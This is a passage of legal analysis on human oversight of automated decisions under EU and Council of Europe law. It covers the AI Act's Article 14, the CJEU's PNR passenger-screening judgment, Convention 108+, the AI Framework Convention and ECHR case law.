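The main criticism of Article 14 is that it requires overseers to be able to act, but doesn't require anyone to show that they do so or that it helps. The bank's provider could supply a clear screen, a page about automation bias and an override button, and the bank could appoint trained clerks with full authority. If the clerks then confirmed every score without reading it, it would be difficult to identify a sentence in Article 14(4) or 26(2) that either company had broken. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the law firm online newsletter In Principle, similarly says the Act clearly calls for human oversight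 but is much less clear about the particular duties of organisations that use AI.

Article 14(1) requires *effective* oversight, and Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks, choose measures against them and test the system. A provider that relies on clerks to catch the model's mistakes should therefore have some evidence that they can. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the legislators left out, such as how to test an interface with real users.

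The reply works better for the provider than for the deployer. A provider can plant errors in 100 test files and count how many the clerks notice, but its test clerks may have ten minutes per file while the bank's clerks have two. The early draft standard on oversight was also primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the Serbian standards institute's listing, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*. Unless the provider's instructions limit workload, neither the provider's duties nor the deployer's might cover the bank's quota.

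### Standards that are still missing

If a provider follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on human oversight, among other subjects.

The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. By the time of that update, they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Human oversight originally shared a draft with logging and transparency but now has its own, prEN 18229-3, which the Luxembourg standards listing on Portail Qualité shows as under development. The part on logging reached the formal comment stage in May 2026, according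 to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

There is also a dispute about who writes these standards. In a case before the European Ombudsman, a complainant had asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and the minutes of one of its working groups. The complainant also submitted a legal paper arguing that the process must respect transparency and rights of participation. The dispute matters beyond procedure if the standard ends up defining "effective" oversight, since companies that sell AI systems would benefit from an undemanding definition.

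The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, but they too appear to have been unfinished in early December. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not bind courts, and they only help to decide whether a system is high-risk. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14.

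### The postponement and older systems

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. The omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the classification rules don't apply yet, so it probably has little effect before December 2027.

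If a provider put a system on the market before the new rules apply, the high-risk duties generally cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include most police and court tools, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Private companies have no such deadline. Under the preamble, a provider may also keep selling new units of an older model as long as the design stays the same. A bank that installs its scoring software in November 2027 and never significantly changes it may therefore never have to comply with the oversight rules.

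## Police screening of air passengers and the rule for law enforcement

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive has governed automated decisions by police forces in the EU since 2018, while the AI Act's oversight duties for police systems are still about a year away. The article also covers judicial authorities and other bodies that exercise public powers against crime. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not describe what a human reviewer has to do. The Court of Justice went into more detail in 2022, in a case about software that screens airline passengers for possible terrorists and serious criminals.

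### One exception instead of three

In *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020), an archived UK copy of part of the directive, Article 11(1) requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an "adverse legal effect" on someone or significantly affect them, unless an EU or national law authorises them. That law must provide safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller". The controller is the organisation responsible for the data, so a police force can have one of its own officers do the review.

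Article 22 of the GDPR has two further exceptions, for contracts and explicit consent. A contract exception would make little sense between the police and a suspect. Nor would a consent exception, because, according to recital 35 of *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), someone whom the police can order to comply has no free choice.

The word "adverse" makes Article 11 slightly narrower than Article 22. If software automatically cancelled a small speeding fine, Article 11 probably wouldn't apply, although the decision would have a legal effect on the driver. But the word "prohibited" means that a suspect does not have to object before the ban applies, which avoids the long dispute over whether people have to invoke Article 22.

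The directive gives less help to someone who wants to challenge the result, because its binding text mentions only human intervention and the other safeguards appear in recital 38.

| Safeguard | GDPR, for decisions based on contract or consent | Law Enforcement Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention | Article 22(3) | Article 11(1) |
| Expressing a point of view | Article 22(3) | Recital 38 only |
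| Challenging the decision | Article 22(3) | Recital 38 only |
| Explanation of the decision | Recital 71, and the right of access as the Court of Justice interprets it | Recital 38 only |

The wording of Article 11 would let a state comply by having a second officer reread the file without hearing from the suspect, but a court might not accept this. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's vague phrase "suitable measures" to include a hearing and a way to challenge the decision. It could interpret "appropriate safeguards" in Article 11 the same way, with recital 38 as support.

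Article 11 is stricter than Article 22 because paragraph 3 requires states to prohibit profiling that results in discrimination based on sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, religion or health. This ban is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so even an officer's careful review can't make such profiling lawful.

### The Working Party's 2017 opinion

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive* (2017) came out less than two months after its draft guidelines on the GDPR and contains much the same test for a reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision and must review all the relevant data, including anything the person affected has added. This last requirement fills part of the gap in Article 11, because it implies that the person must have a chance to add something. But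 the opinion is soft law, and a state can ignore it.

The Working Party applied this test only to human intervention as a remedy. For the threshold, it defined solely automated decision-making as deciding by technological means "without human involvement", and it did not repeat its warning against fabricated involvement. It probably didn't mean that any officer's signature would count as human involvement, because it called the GDPR guidelines relevant to the directive, "albeit with important caveats". Still, a police force that relied on signatures could defend the practice more easily under the opinion than under the guidelines.

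One of the Article 29 Working Party's examples of a significant effect is a passenger who can't board a plane because their name is on a blacklist. A remedy may achieve little in this field, since a later review won't get the passenger onto the missed flight, and the passenger may not know there is a decision to review. Unlike the GDPR, the directive does not expressly require the police to tell people about automated decisions. The Working Party thought that a more general duty to inform might cover such decisions, particularly when the police had collected data without the person's knowledge, but states can restrict that duty to protect investigations.

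For these reasons, a check before anyone acts on a match helps the passenger much more than a right to complain afterwards. The EU's rules on passenger records require such a check for every match.

### From a booking to a match

A passenger name record (PNR) is an airline's file on a booking, including information such as the route, payment, contact details and baggage. Under the EU's 2016 PNR Directive, airlines send these records to a Passenger Information Unit in each country, generally 24 to 48 hours before departure. The unit's software looks for matches, or "hits", in two ways.

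The screening compares passengers with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for. A woman might produce a hit because she has the same name as a fugitive. The reviewer can often tell whether she is the fugitive by comparing dates of birth.

The software also applies criteria that the unit has set in advance to find people the police don't yet know about. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) gives examples such as a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, an oddly long and expensive route, or luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay. Hits on these criteria are much harder to review, because there may be no simple fact to check. A passenger who takes one small bag for a month abroad may be a courier, or may be staying with family and able to wash clothes there.

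A member of the unit's staff must review each hit individually by "non-automated means" before the unit may pass the passenger's data to the police or another competent authority. Those authorities may not rely only on the automated processing to take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on the passenger or significantly affects them. Article 11 would let a national law make an exception to this rule, but the PNR Directive has none.

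In July 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian non-profit association, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the PNR Directive. The association objected to the collection and screening of so much data about people who were not suspected of anything. The Belgian Constitutional Court later referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to that court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

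### What the Court required of the review

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly. The judges accepted that the software would make mistakes, because it works with unverified data and preset criteria. They noted that individual review in 2018 and 2019 found at least five out of six hits to be wrong. They concluded that the system's suitability for fighting crime "essentially depends" on the human check working properly.

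This gives the reviewer a bigger legal role than the clerk has in the bank example. If reviewers confirm every hit, the state loses much of its justification for screening all passengers.

The Court set several requirements for the review:

- Member states must lay down clear and precise rules to guide and support the reviewers. Each unit must also have objective criteria for checking whether a hit really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing is free of discrimination.
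- Reviewers within a unit must follow a uniform practice. Two passengers with the same booking pattern should not get different results because different officers were on duty.
- The unit must document the individual review as well as the automated processing, so that it and others can check whether both were lawful. Uber lacked convincing evidence of this kind in Amsterdam.
- The authorities must enable the person concerned to understand how the assessment criteria, the program and the review criteria work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. They don't necessarily have to disclose the criteria themselves at this stage.
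- If the person does go to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. So must the person, except where there is a threat to state security.

The unit also needs enough staff and equipment to carry out the review. When the police receive a hit, they must take the reviewer's result into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's.

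Perhaps the most useful requirement is that the unit must not pass on a hit if the review has found nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion. It also must not pass on a hit if there is reason to believe that the processing led to a discriminatory result. The reviewer therefore needs a reason to confirm a hit, whereas a clerk reviewing credit scores usually needs a reason to override one. Under the Court's rule, a reviewer who runs out of time without finding anything suspicious should not pass on the hit.

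### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

The Court held that units may not use machine-learning systems that can change their own assessment process, criteria or weightings without human intervention or review. Its first reason was that the directive allows only "pre-determined" criteria, and a system that changes its criteria during use doesn't meet that description.

The Court's second reason was that if nobody can understand why a program produced a hit, the individual review could become redundant and the passenger could lose an effective remedy. Suppose the software flags the passenger with the small bag without showing why. A reviewer could examine the booking afresh and find nothing suspicious, but couldn't tell whether the luggage or a surname common in one ethnic group had triggered the hit. The reviewer therefore couldn't check for discrimination as the Court requires.

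Scholars disagree about how much this excludes. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls it a "de facto ban" on machine learning that does not guarantee an effective remedy. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, interprets it more narrowly, as covering systems that adapt without human control or are too opaque to challenge. Thönnes, who had worked for an organisation that brought a similar case, warns that security agencies could get around it by choosing "the right AI systems". Kuşkonmaz doubts this would be easy, because making such systems transparent enough is an unsolved problem.

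A model that learns from old bookings, and that engineers then approve and freeze, may satisfy the word "pre-determined" because it no longer changes its own criteria. If it is a large neural network whose results nobody can explain, the Court's concern about the reviewer and the remedy applies equally. Opacity is therefore likely to be a more lasting obstacle than the requirement that criteria be pre-determined.

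### What a reviewer has to do with 600 matches

Suppose a unit receives 600 hits and five out of six are wrong, as in the Court's figure. That makes 500 wrong hits. A reviewer who rejects only 3% of the 600 hits rejects 18. Even if all 18 rejections are correct, 482 wrong hits still stand.

| Review | Hits rejected | Wrong hits left | Right hits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Rejects 3%, always correctly | 18 | 482 | 100 |
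| Rejects 3% at random | 18 | 485 | 97 |
| Rejects 500 at random | 500 | 83 | 17 |
| Rejects 500, always correctly | 500 | 0 | 100 |

(The figures for random rejection are averages.) The careful reviewer who rejects 3% of the hits hardly helps the passengers, because 83% of the hits were wrong before the review and 83% of those the unit passes on are still wrong. Even a reviewer who made no mistakes would have to reject more than 400 of the 600 hits for right hits to outnumber wrong ones.

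A low override rate proves little on its own, but here the unit knows that most of the software's hits are wrong. If *W* hits are wrong and the reviewer rejects *R*, at least *W* − *R* wrong hits remain, however good the reviewer's judgment is. A real review must therefore reject at least roughly as many hits as the software gets wrong. This is not sufficient, because a reviewer who rejects 500 hits at random has the right override rate but still passes on mostly wrong hits.

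The real reviewers rejected far more than 3%. According to the European Commission, the software flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and units passed on 0.11% after review, so reviewers dropped about 81% of the hits. In 2018, the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%, so they dropped about 84%. The Court's "at least" five out of six, or 83%, was therefore slightly too strong for 2019.

These statistics, however, count a hit as wrong when a reviewer rejects it, so the error rate is actually the rate at which reviewers override the software. If reviewers had confirmed 97% of the hits without reading them, the same method would have shown that only 3% were wrong. The reviewers may also have forwarded wrong hits or rejected correct ones. To find out, a unit would need independent evidence, such as planted test cases or a record of what the police later learned about the passengers.

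National error rates may also differ widely from the European average. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023), an article from the University of Groningen, cites reports of a 99.7% false positive rate in Germany and 0.1% correct hits in Austria. These reports may count errors differently from the Commission. But at the German rate, about 598 of the 600 hits would be wrong, and a reviewer who rejected 500 would still leave about 98 wrong ones.

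Thönnes argues that high error rates are close to a mathematical certainty, because so few passengers are terrorists or serious criminals. If 100 passengers in a million are, software that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others produces about 1,000 wrong hits and 90 right ones. About 92% of its hits are then wrong, even though the software is fairly accurate. Better software would help, but the reviewer will probably always have to reject most of its hits.

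### Discrimination in the manual review

The Court expected the reviewers to remove discriminatory results as well as ordinary mistakes. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* criticises the Court for overlooking automation bias, including selective automation bias, and the mistakes that a heavy workload makes more likely. It also objects that the Court required clear review criteria without explaining what they should contain. Thönnes could not find such criteria in the judgment either.

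The criticism about automation bias seems right. The judges made the whole system depend on the review but never discussed whether reviewers might defer to the software. Their silence on the content of the criteria is easier to defend, since good reasons for suspicion differ between drug smuggling and terrorism, and courts usually leave such detail to others. Even so, they could have set a minimum, such as requiring reviewers to write down a reason for each hit they confirm.

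Better criteria for individual cases wouldn't show whether a rule flags some groups more often than others. Suppose a rule about late bookings flags 60 out of 10,000 passengers from one ethnic group and 20 out of 10,000 from another. Each booking may look equally suspicious to the reviewer, and the difference appears only when someone compares the groups. The PNR Directive bans processing data that reveals ethnicity or religion, and national authorities told the Commission that their systems filter it out. The ban protects passengers' privacy but leaves units with little direct evidence for the comparison.

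The police can't easily make up for this. The Court required them to ensure that both the software and the review were free of discrimination, but according to the Groningen article, they can at most check whether the unit followed its own procedures.

### What states have done since

By 2020, before the judgment, every member state legally required manual review of hits. But the Commission found that four states had not correctly adopted the ban on discriminatory criteria, and that five had left out the duty not to discriminate in the decisions that follow.

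Thönnes predicted that most national laws would clash with the judgment and that years of litigation would follow. According to Kuşkonmaz, governments at first argued mainly about which flights they could still screen. The Court had ruled that states may screen all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine terrorist threat, and must otherwise select particular routes, travel patterns or airports. The member states disagreed on how to make the selection. French officials thought units could collect every passenger's data and then process only the records from selected flights. German officials replied that this filtering would itself process everybody's data indiscriminately.

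Kuşkonmaz notes that most of the screening concerned flights within the EU, so the outcome also matters for the reviewers. If states screened fewer of these flights, the software would produce fewer hits and the reviewers would have more time to check each one.

It is less clear whether the units have written the objective review criteria that the Court required. According to the Groningen article, there is little public information even about how the software works. A passenger stopped by police at the gate may therefore be unable to find out whether anyone applied such criteria to their case unless they go to court and the judges ask for the record.

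## Council of Europe treaties and recommendations

The Council of Europe includes countries outside the EU, such as Armenia and Turkey, where people cannot rely on EU law. Two of its treaties, the data protection treaty Convention 108+ and the 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, are directly relevant to automated decisions, but neither appears to have been in force in early December 2026. The European Convention on Human Rights is in force in every member state, but its drafters, who finished it in 1950, did not have computers in mind.

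### The right to be heard in Convention 108+

Article 9(1)(a) of the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018) gives everyone a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". The wording before the quoted condition closely resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, but the condition makes this a different kind of rule, because an organisation may automate the decision as long as it considers the person's views. Unlike Article 22, the article does not limit automation to contracts, consent or decisions authorised by law. For example, a bank could let software refuse every loan application below a cut-off if it considered the applicants' views.

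The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Protocol amending the Convention* (2018) describes this as a right to challenge the decision by putting forward one's point of view and arguments "in a meaningful manner". "Meaningful" here describes the contribution of the person affected, whereas in the EU guidelines of the same year it describes the reviewer's work. The person affected should be able to show that the data may be wrong, the profile does not suit their situation, or something else should change the result.

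Neither the article nor the commentary on it mentions a human reviewer. The drafters left open who has to receive the person's views, and expected that it would usually be the organisation responsible for the data. How much work this creates for a human depends on the argument:

- **The applicant says they repaid a debt.** The bank can correct the record and run the software again. The new decision may still be fully automated, but the bank has taken the applicant's view into consideration.
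- **The applicant says the profile does not fit.** Suppose they are a teacher on unpaid leave with a contract to return in September, and the model treats them like anyone else without a salary. If the software has no field for this, correcting the data doesn't help. Someone has to be able to set the score aside.

Software can now read the teacher's letter too, so a bank might argue that a language model had considered it. The text does not clearly rule this out. The best argument against it is the preamble's reference to human dignity, which, according to the explanatory report, requires safeguards so that people are not treated as "mere objects". A bank that used one automated system to decide a complaint about another would have trouble meeting that standard, although a court could reasonably want clearer wording before requiring a human to consider the complaint.

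The timing is better for the applicant than under the GDPR. The explanatory report envisages that people can point out inaccurate data "before it is used", whereas human intervention under Article 22(3) usually comes after the refusal. If the Austrian electricity customer had known about his wrong score, he could have objected before the supplier rejected him.

| | Convention 108+ | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
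| When an organisation may fully automate a significant decision | When it considers the person's views, or when a law with suitable safeguards authorises the decision | When it can rely on a contract, a law or explicit consent |
| Hearing | Part of the right itself | A separate safeguard, normally after the decision |
| Human reviewer | No express requirement | Article 22(3), for decisions based on contract or consent |
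| Right to know the reasoning | Whenever an organisation applies the results of processing to the person | Only for solely automated decisions, on the Amsterdam court's reading |

Article 9(2) makes a large exception to this right for decisions authorised by a law that lays down "suitable measures" to protect the person. The Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that "suitable measures" in the GDPR include human intervention and a hearing, but its judgments do not bind countries outside the EU. A country outside the EU might authorise automated benefit refusals and offer only regular audits as a safeguard. The claimant could fairly object that an audit gives them no chance to state their case. Article 11 also lets states restrict the right for purposes such as investigating crime, if the restriction is set out in law, is necessary and proportionate, and respects the essence of the right.

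Convention 108+ also leaves unclear whether a decision counts as automated when a clerk confirms every score. The explanatory report refers to "purely automated" decisions and to credit assessments "by a software only", but doesn't explain how much a human has to do for a decision to fall outside the article. A bank could argue that its clerk had done enough. However, the drafters took care to keep the treaty consistent with the GDPR, which gives national courts a reason to use the EU's test of meaningful involvement.

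### Reasons for decisions that a human makes

Article 9(1)(c) may be more useful than the rule on automated decisions. It gives people a right to know "the reasoning underlying data processing" when an organisation applies the results to them. It does not contain the word "solely", so an Uber driver whose account a human closed after a fraud alert could ask how the software produced the alert, even if the human had investigated properly. The Amsterdam court denied drivers that right under the GDPR.

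The wording is close to Article 3 of the French law of 1978. In the explanatory report's credit scoring example, the applicant is entitled to know the logic that led to a "yes" or "no", not just information about the decision.

States have to write the rights in Convention 108+ into national law, and a committee of the treaty's parties evaluates how well they have done so. There is no special court where people can bring a claim against a state for breaching the convention. Supervision is also limited in criminal justice, because data protection authorities have no power over courts acting in their judicial capacity.

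The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's governing body, adopted the treaty in 2018 and urged states to bring it into force within three years of its opening for signature. It is still not in force. It needs 38 ratifications, and the 34th came only on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). In June, the treaty's committee again urged the remaining states to ratify, according to the Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026). The original 1981 convention applies in the meantime, but it contains no right concerning automated decisions.

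### Oversight in the Framework Convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers AI systems from design to retirement. Three of its articles are relevant to human intervention.

Article 8 of the AI Framework Convention requires states to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. It resembles Article 14 of the AI Act but omits the word "human". Amoroso, in *Is there a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, interprets "oversight" as supervision by institutions. On that reading, a state could comply by giving a regulator power to audit credit models, even if nobody at the bank looked at the scores.

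Article 14 concerns remedies for violations of human rights. States must ensure that affected people can get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed", and can complain to an authority. As in the Platform Work Directive, people have the right to information even if a human took part in the decision. But states must provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations require and their legal systems allow, so the article mostly supports remedies that people should already have.

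Article 15 is the most likely basis for human review. It requires states to make effective procedural safeguards available when an AI system significantly affects someone's enjoyment of human rights. A first draft in 2022 included human oversight among those safeguards (Amoroso, 2026, *Human Oversight as a Procedural Safeguard*), but the final text does not list it.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) gives human oversight as an example of an effective safeguard where a system makes or substantially informs a decision that affects human rights. This can include human review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the people responsible should have the necessary competence, training and authority, which deployers must also look for under the AI Act.

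A state therefore has a choice that it does not have under the GDPR. It could require an official to examine each benefit refusal before it takes effect, or let software refuse claims and offer a review later. The second option is cheaper, but only claimants who complain would get a review.

Treaty law determines how far an explanatory report is binding. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, courts interpret a treaty's words in their context and can use the drafting history to confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity. The report on Convention 108+, which the Committee of Ministers endorsed, states that it forms part of that context. Amoroso concludes that the report on the Framework Convention is useful for interpretation but is not an authoritative source of obligations. Only the Framework Convention report, which therefore has the weaker legal status, includes a human reviewer.

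Amoroso (2026), in *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard*, looks for a firmer basis for requiring human review in states' existing duty to protect people against human rights violations. If software creates a serious risk of such violations and human review is the effective way to prevent them, a state may have to require it even though Article 15 doesn't mention it. The argument is plausible for decisions such as detention or the removal of a child, where a mistake causes serious harm at once. Unless the refusal was discriminatory or misused personal data, it is weaker for a loan, since nobody has a human right to one. Amoroso also sets practical conditions for the review to work, which concern the system's design, the operator's training and the organisation around them. The Dutch authority's tool covers much the same topics.

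The legal analysis *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that the treaty's obligations are not necessarily weaker for being more abstract than those of the AI Act, which sorts systems by risk. States have to apply the treaty consistently with human rights law, and its principles can in turn guide the development of that law. This may help a judge with a difficult case, but it is of little use to an official who has to decide how many files a reviewer can check in a day.

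### Private companies and national security

The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must announce its choice in a declaration.

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, lists three differing declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify them. The EU will apply the principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act, and adds that other EU laws may contribute.

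The treaty therefore changes very little for a bank in the EU. If it entered into force before December 2027, the EU would have promised to implement it through oversight rules that did not yet apply to the bank.

States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although they must still respect international human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. Ordinary policing is not exempt, but the boundary is uncertain in practice. A government might classify a system that flags suspected terrorists as national security, while the same software looking for drug couriers would be law enforcement. The suspected terrorists would then lose the safeguards in Article 15, and might never learn how the government had classified the system.

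By June 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. The European Union ratified it on 15 May. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The November list, as of late that month, shows no change for either treaty.

The treaty will enter into force just over three months after its fifth ratification, provided that at least three of the five are by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts only towards the total of five, because it is not a member state. The treaty still needs three more ratifications, at least two from member states. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so those two will probably have to come from elsewhere in Europe, perhaps Norway, Switzerland or the UK. Even if all three ratified in December 2026, the treaty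 could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

### Recommendations for all sectors

Until the treaties enter into force, the most explicit Council of Europe standards on human involvement are in the Committee of Ministers' non-binding recommendations to governments.

Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1, adopted in April 2020, concerns the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems in the public and private sectors. Under its guidelines, contesting a decision should include an opportunity to be heard, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision. These safeguards go further than those in Convention 108+, and arguably further than those in the GDPR. A claimant entitled to a non-automated decision can expect a person to decide the matter afresh, whereas a reviewer can intervene just by checking whether the software applied its rules correctly.

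The recommendation also states that people should not be able to waive this right. For example, a bank could not use a loan application form that makes the applicant give up any review. Companies should keep human reviewers accessible and allow direct contact.

Under the recommendation, states should also ensure that people can recognise from the first interaction when an algorithm takes or aids a decision that significantly affects their rights. Because this includes decisions that an algorithm only aids, a bank could not avoid the requirement by showing that a clerk made the decision. Of all the Council of Europe's texts, the recommendation gives the bank's applicant the most complete protection, but it does not bind the bank.

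Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)8 on profiling, from November 2021, replaced a 2010 text. It builds on Convention 108+ and introduces a category of high-risk profiling, which includes profiling that has legal effects or a significant impact on people. Its main addition is that protection starts with the profile, whether or not a solely automated decision follows. This would help taxpayers whom the Dutch tax office's selection software repeatedly flags.

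The committee of the original Convention 108 had already warned in its 2019 guidelines on artificial intelligence that officials may rely too heavily on a system or be afraid to challenge it. It wanted them to remain free not to follow the system's recommendations. The experience of the Polish employment office staff, whose software recorded every change they made, shows why formal freedom may not be enough.

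The newest text is the Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in April by its Steering Committee for Human Rights. It explains the technology, then sets out the relevant principles of the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Social Charter, a treaty on social and economic rights, without creating new rights. It then applies these principles to uses of AI in selected parts of the public sector, with examples of good practice from member states. An official buying a system can therefore start from a particular use and find the relevant case law, which is harder to do with the broader recommendations. The handbook is less useful to the bank's applicant because it concentrates on public bodies.

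### What the European Convention on Human Rights may require

The European Convention on Human Rights is the only treaty discussed here that people can enforce in an international court. It binds states, so the loan applicant could not bring a case against the bank at the European Court of Human Rights, only against the state for failing to protect them. The Court does not appear to have ruled on what a person must do for their review of an automated decision to count as meaningful, but its older judgments about human decision-makers suggest some requirements.

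**Article 6** guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal in criminal cases and in disputes over civil rights. It covers many benefit claims but not ordinary tax assessments or decisions about whether a foreigner may enter a country, so it would not have helped most people affected by the Home Office's visa tool.

The article does not prevent an authority from making the first decision by software. But if the dispute concerns civil rights, a court must be able to examine the relevant facts and law. In *Terra Woningen v. the Netherlands* (1996), a Dutch court treated a provincial authority's finding of soil pollution as settled, and the Strasbourg court found a violation because the judge had not examined a decisive question. The same reasoning should apply if a judge treats a risk score as settled.

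It may be hard to prove that a judge failed to examine a case with due care. In *Kraska v. Switzerland* (1993), a judge remarked during public deliberations that he had not had time to study the whole file. The European Court of Human Rights still found no violation, because nothing showed that the judges had failed to examine the appeal with due care. Evidence that a judge rarely overrides an automated system is therefore unlikely to be enough on its own.

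The closest case so far is probably *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation, relying decisively on data showing that he had used an encrypted messaging app. The Strasbourg court criticised them for presuming guilt almost automatically from this data, and found that he had not had a real opportunity to challenge it. Human judges had heard the case at every stage. The data was electronic evidence, not an algorithm's prediction, but the judgment suggests that a human decision can be unfair when one digital indicator effectively determines it.

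In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the Court held that a tribunal must consist of judges with technical competence and moral integrity. The case concerned irregular judicial appointments, not software, but it is difficult to see how a program could have moral integrity in the sense the Court meant, and so how it could serve as a tribunal.

**Article 8** of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, and it also imposes procedural duties. In *W. v. the United Kingdom* (1987), a case about a father's contact with his child in public care, the Court held that the authority had to ensure that parents' views and interests were made known to it and "duly taken into account". Convention 108+ has a similar requirement for automated decisions, so the right to be heard already has some basis in a treaty that is in force, the European Convention on Human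 Rights. Article 8's procedural duties apply only to decisions that interfere seriously enough with private or family life, and how closely the authority must involve someone depends on what is at stake for them.

Human involvement can also make an interference with privacy worse. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), about the bulk interception of communications, the Court held that the interference increases as the process moves from automated collection and filtering to examination by an analyst. A careful reviewer may be the best protection against arrest for someone flagged by mistake, but may also be the first stranger to read that person's messages. Human review of sensitive data therefore needs its own safeguards, such as limits on what the reviewer can open.

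**Article 13** requires an effective remedy before a national authority for anyone with an arguable claim that the state has violated their rights under the Convention. The authority need not be a court, but its powers affect whether the remedy is effective. In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), a panel reviewed the deportation of a man whom the government considered a security threat. He had no lawyer before the panel and received just an outline of the case against him, and the panel could only advise the minister. The Court held that this was not an effective remedy. A benefits office would have a similar weakness if its reviewers could only recommend changes and no other body could correct the decision.

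The Court has begun to deal with newer technology. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it found violations after the Moscow police used facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful lone protester. It called for detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, but its decision did not depend on how carefully an officer had checked the match. Applicants must normally go through their national courts first, and a case that succeeds there rarely reaches Strasbourg. The SyRI litigation, for example, ended in The Hague because the Dutch government did not appeal.

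## Ethics principles for courts, prisons and probation

The most detailed European guidance on AI in courts comes from the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body. CEPEJ advises member states on how to run their courts but cannot make law. Its *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018) contains five principles. Four concern fundamental rights, discrimination, the quality and security of data, and transparency. The fifth, "under user control", is about human intervention. The "user" can be the judge who works with a system or the person whose case it processes.

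### What the fifth principle gives judges and parties

Suppose software estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and a judge has to decide whether to release him before trial. Under the fifth principle, the judge should be able at any moment to review the decisions and data used to produce the score. The judge should also be free to depart from the score because of the particulars of the case, for example if the defendant has since found a job and somewhere to live.

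The charter's wording does not rule out binding outputs altogether, since judges should "continue not to be necessarily bound" and users should be told whether a system's solutions are binding. CEPEJ may have been thinking of online dispute resolution, which the charter also covers.

The defendant should be told clearly about any earlier AI processing of his case, and should have a right to object so that a court hears the case directly. This right is broader than the EU rules on solely automated decisions, because he could object even if a judge had considered the AI's score carefully.

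However, CEPEJ did not explain what a successful objection achieves. A court has arguably heard a case directly even if the score is still in the judge's file. The objection would be more useful if the judge had to decide without seeing the score. But defendants with low scores would have no reason to object, so a judge who noticed a missing score might guess that it was high. To prevent this, a court would have to withhold scores from judges by default or hide objections from them.

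### Reservations about risk scores

CEPEJ sorted possible uses of AI into four groups, from those it encouraged, such as better searches of case law, to those it would consider only with "the most extreme reservations". The last group included profiling individuals in criminal cases. CEPEJ objected mainly to judging a person by the past behaviour of a group, when European sentencing aims at rehabilitation and a sanction that fits the individual. It gave the example of Italy, whose code of criminal procedure excludes expert opinions on an accused person's tendency to commit crime. The French law of 1978 had a similar purpose.

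CEPEJ was more positive about software that helps probation services gather information faster for a human to assess.

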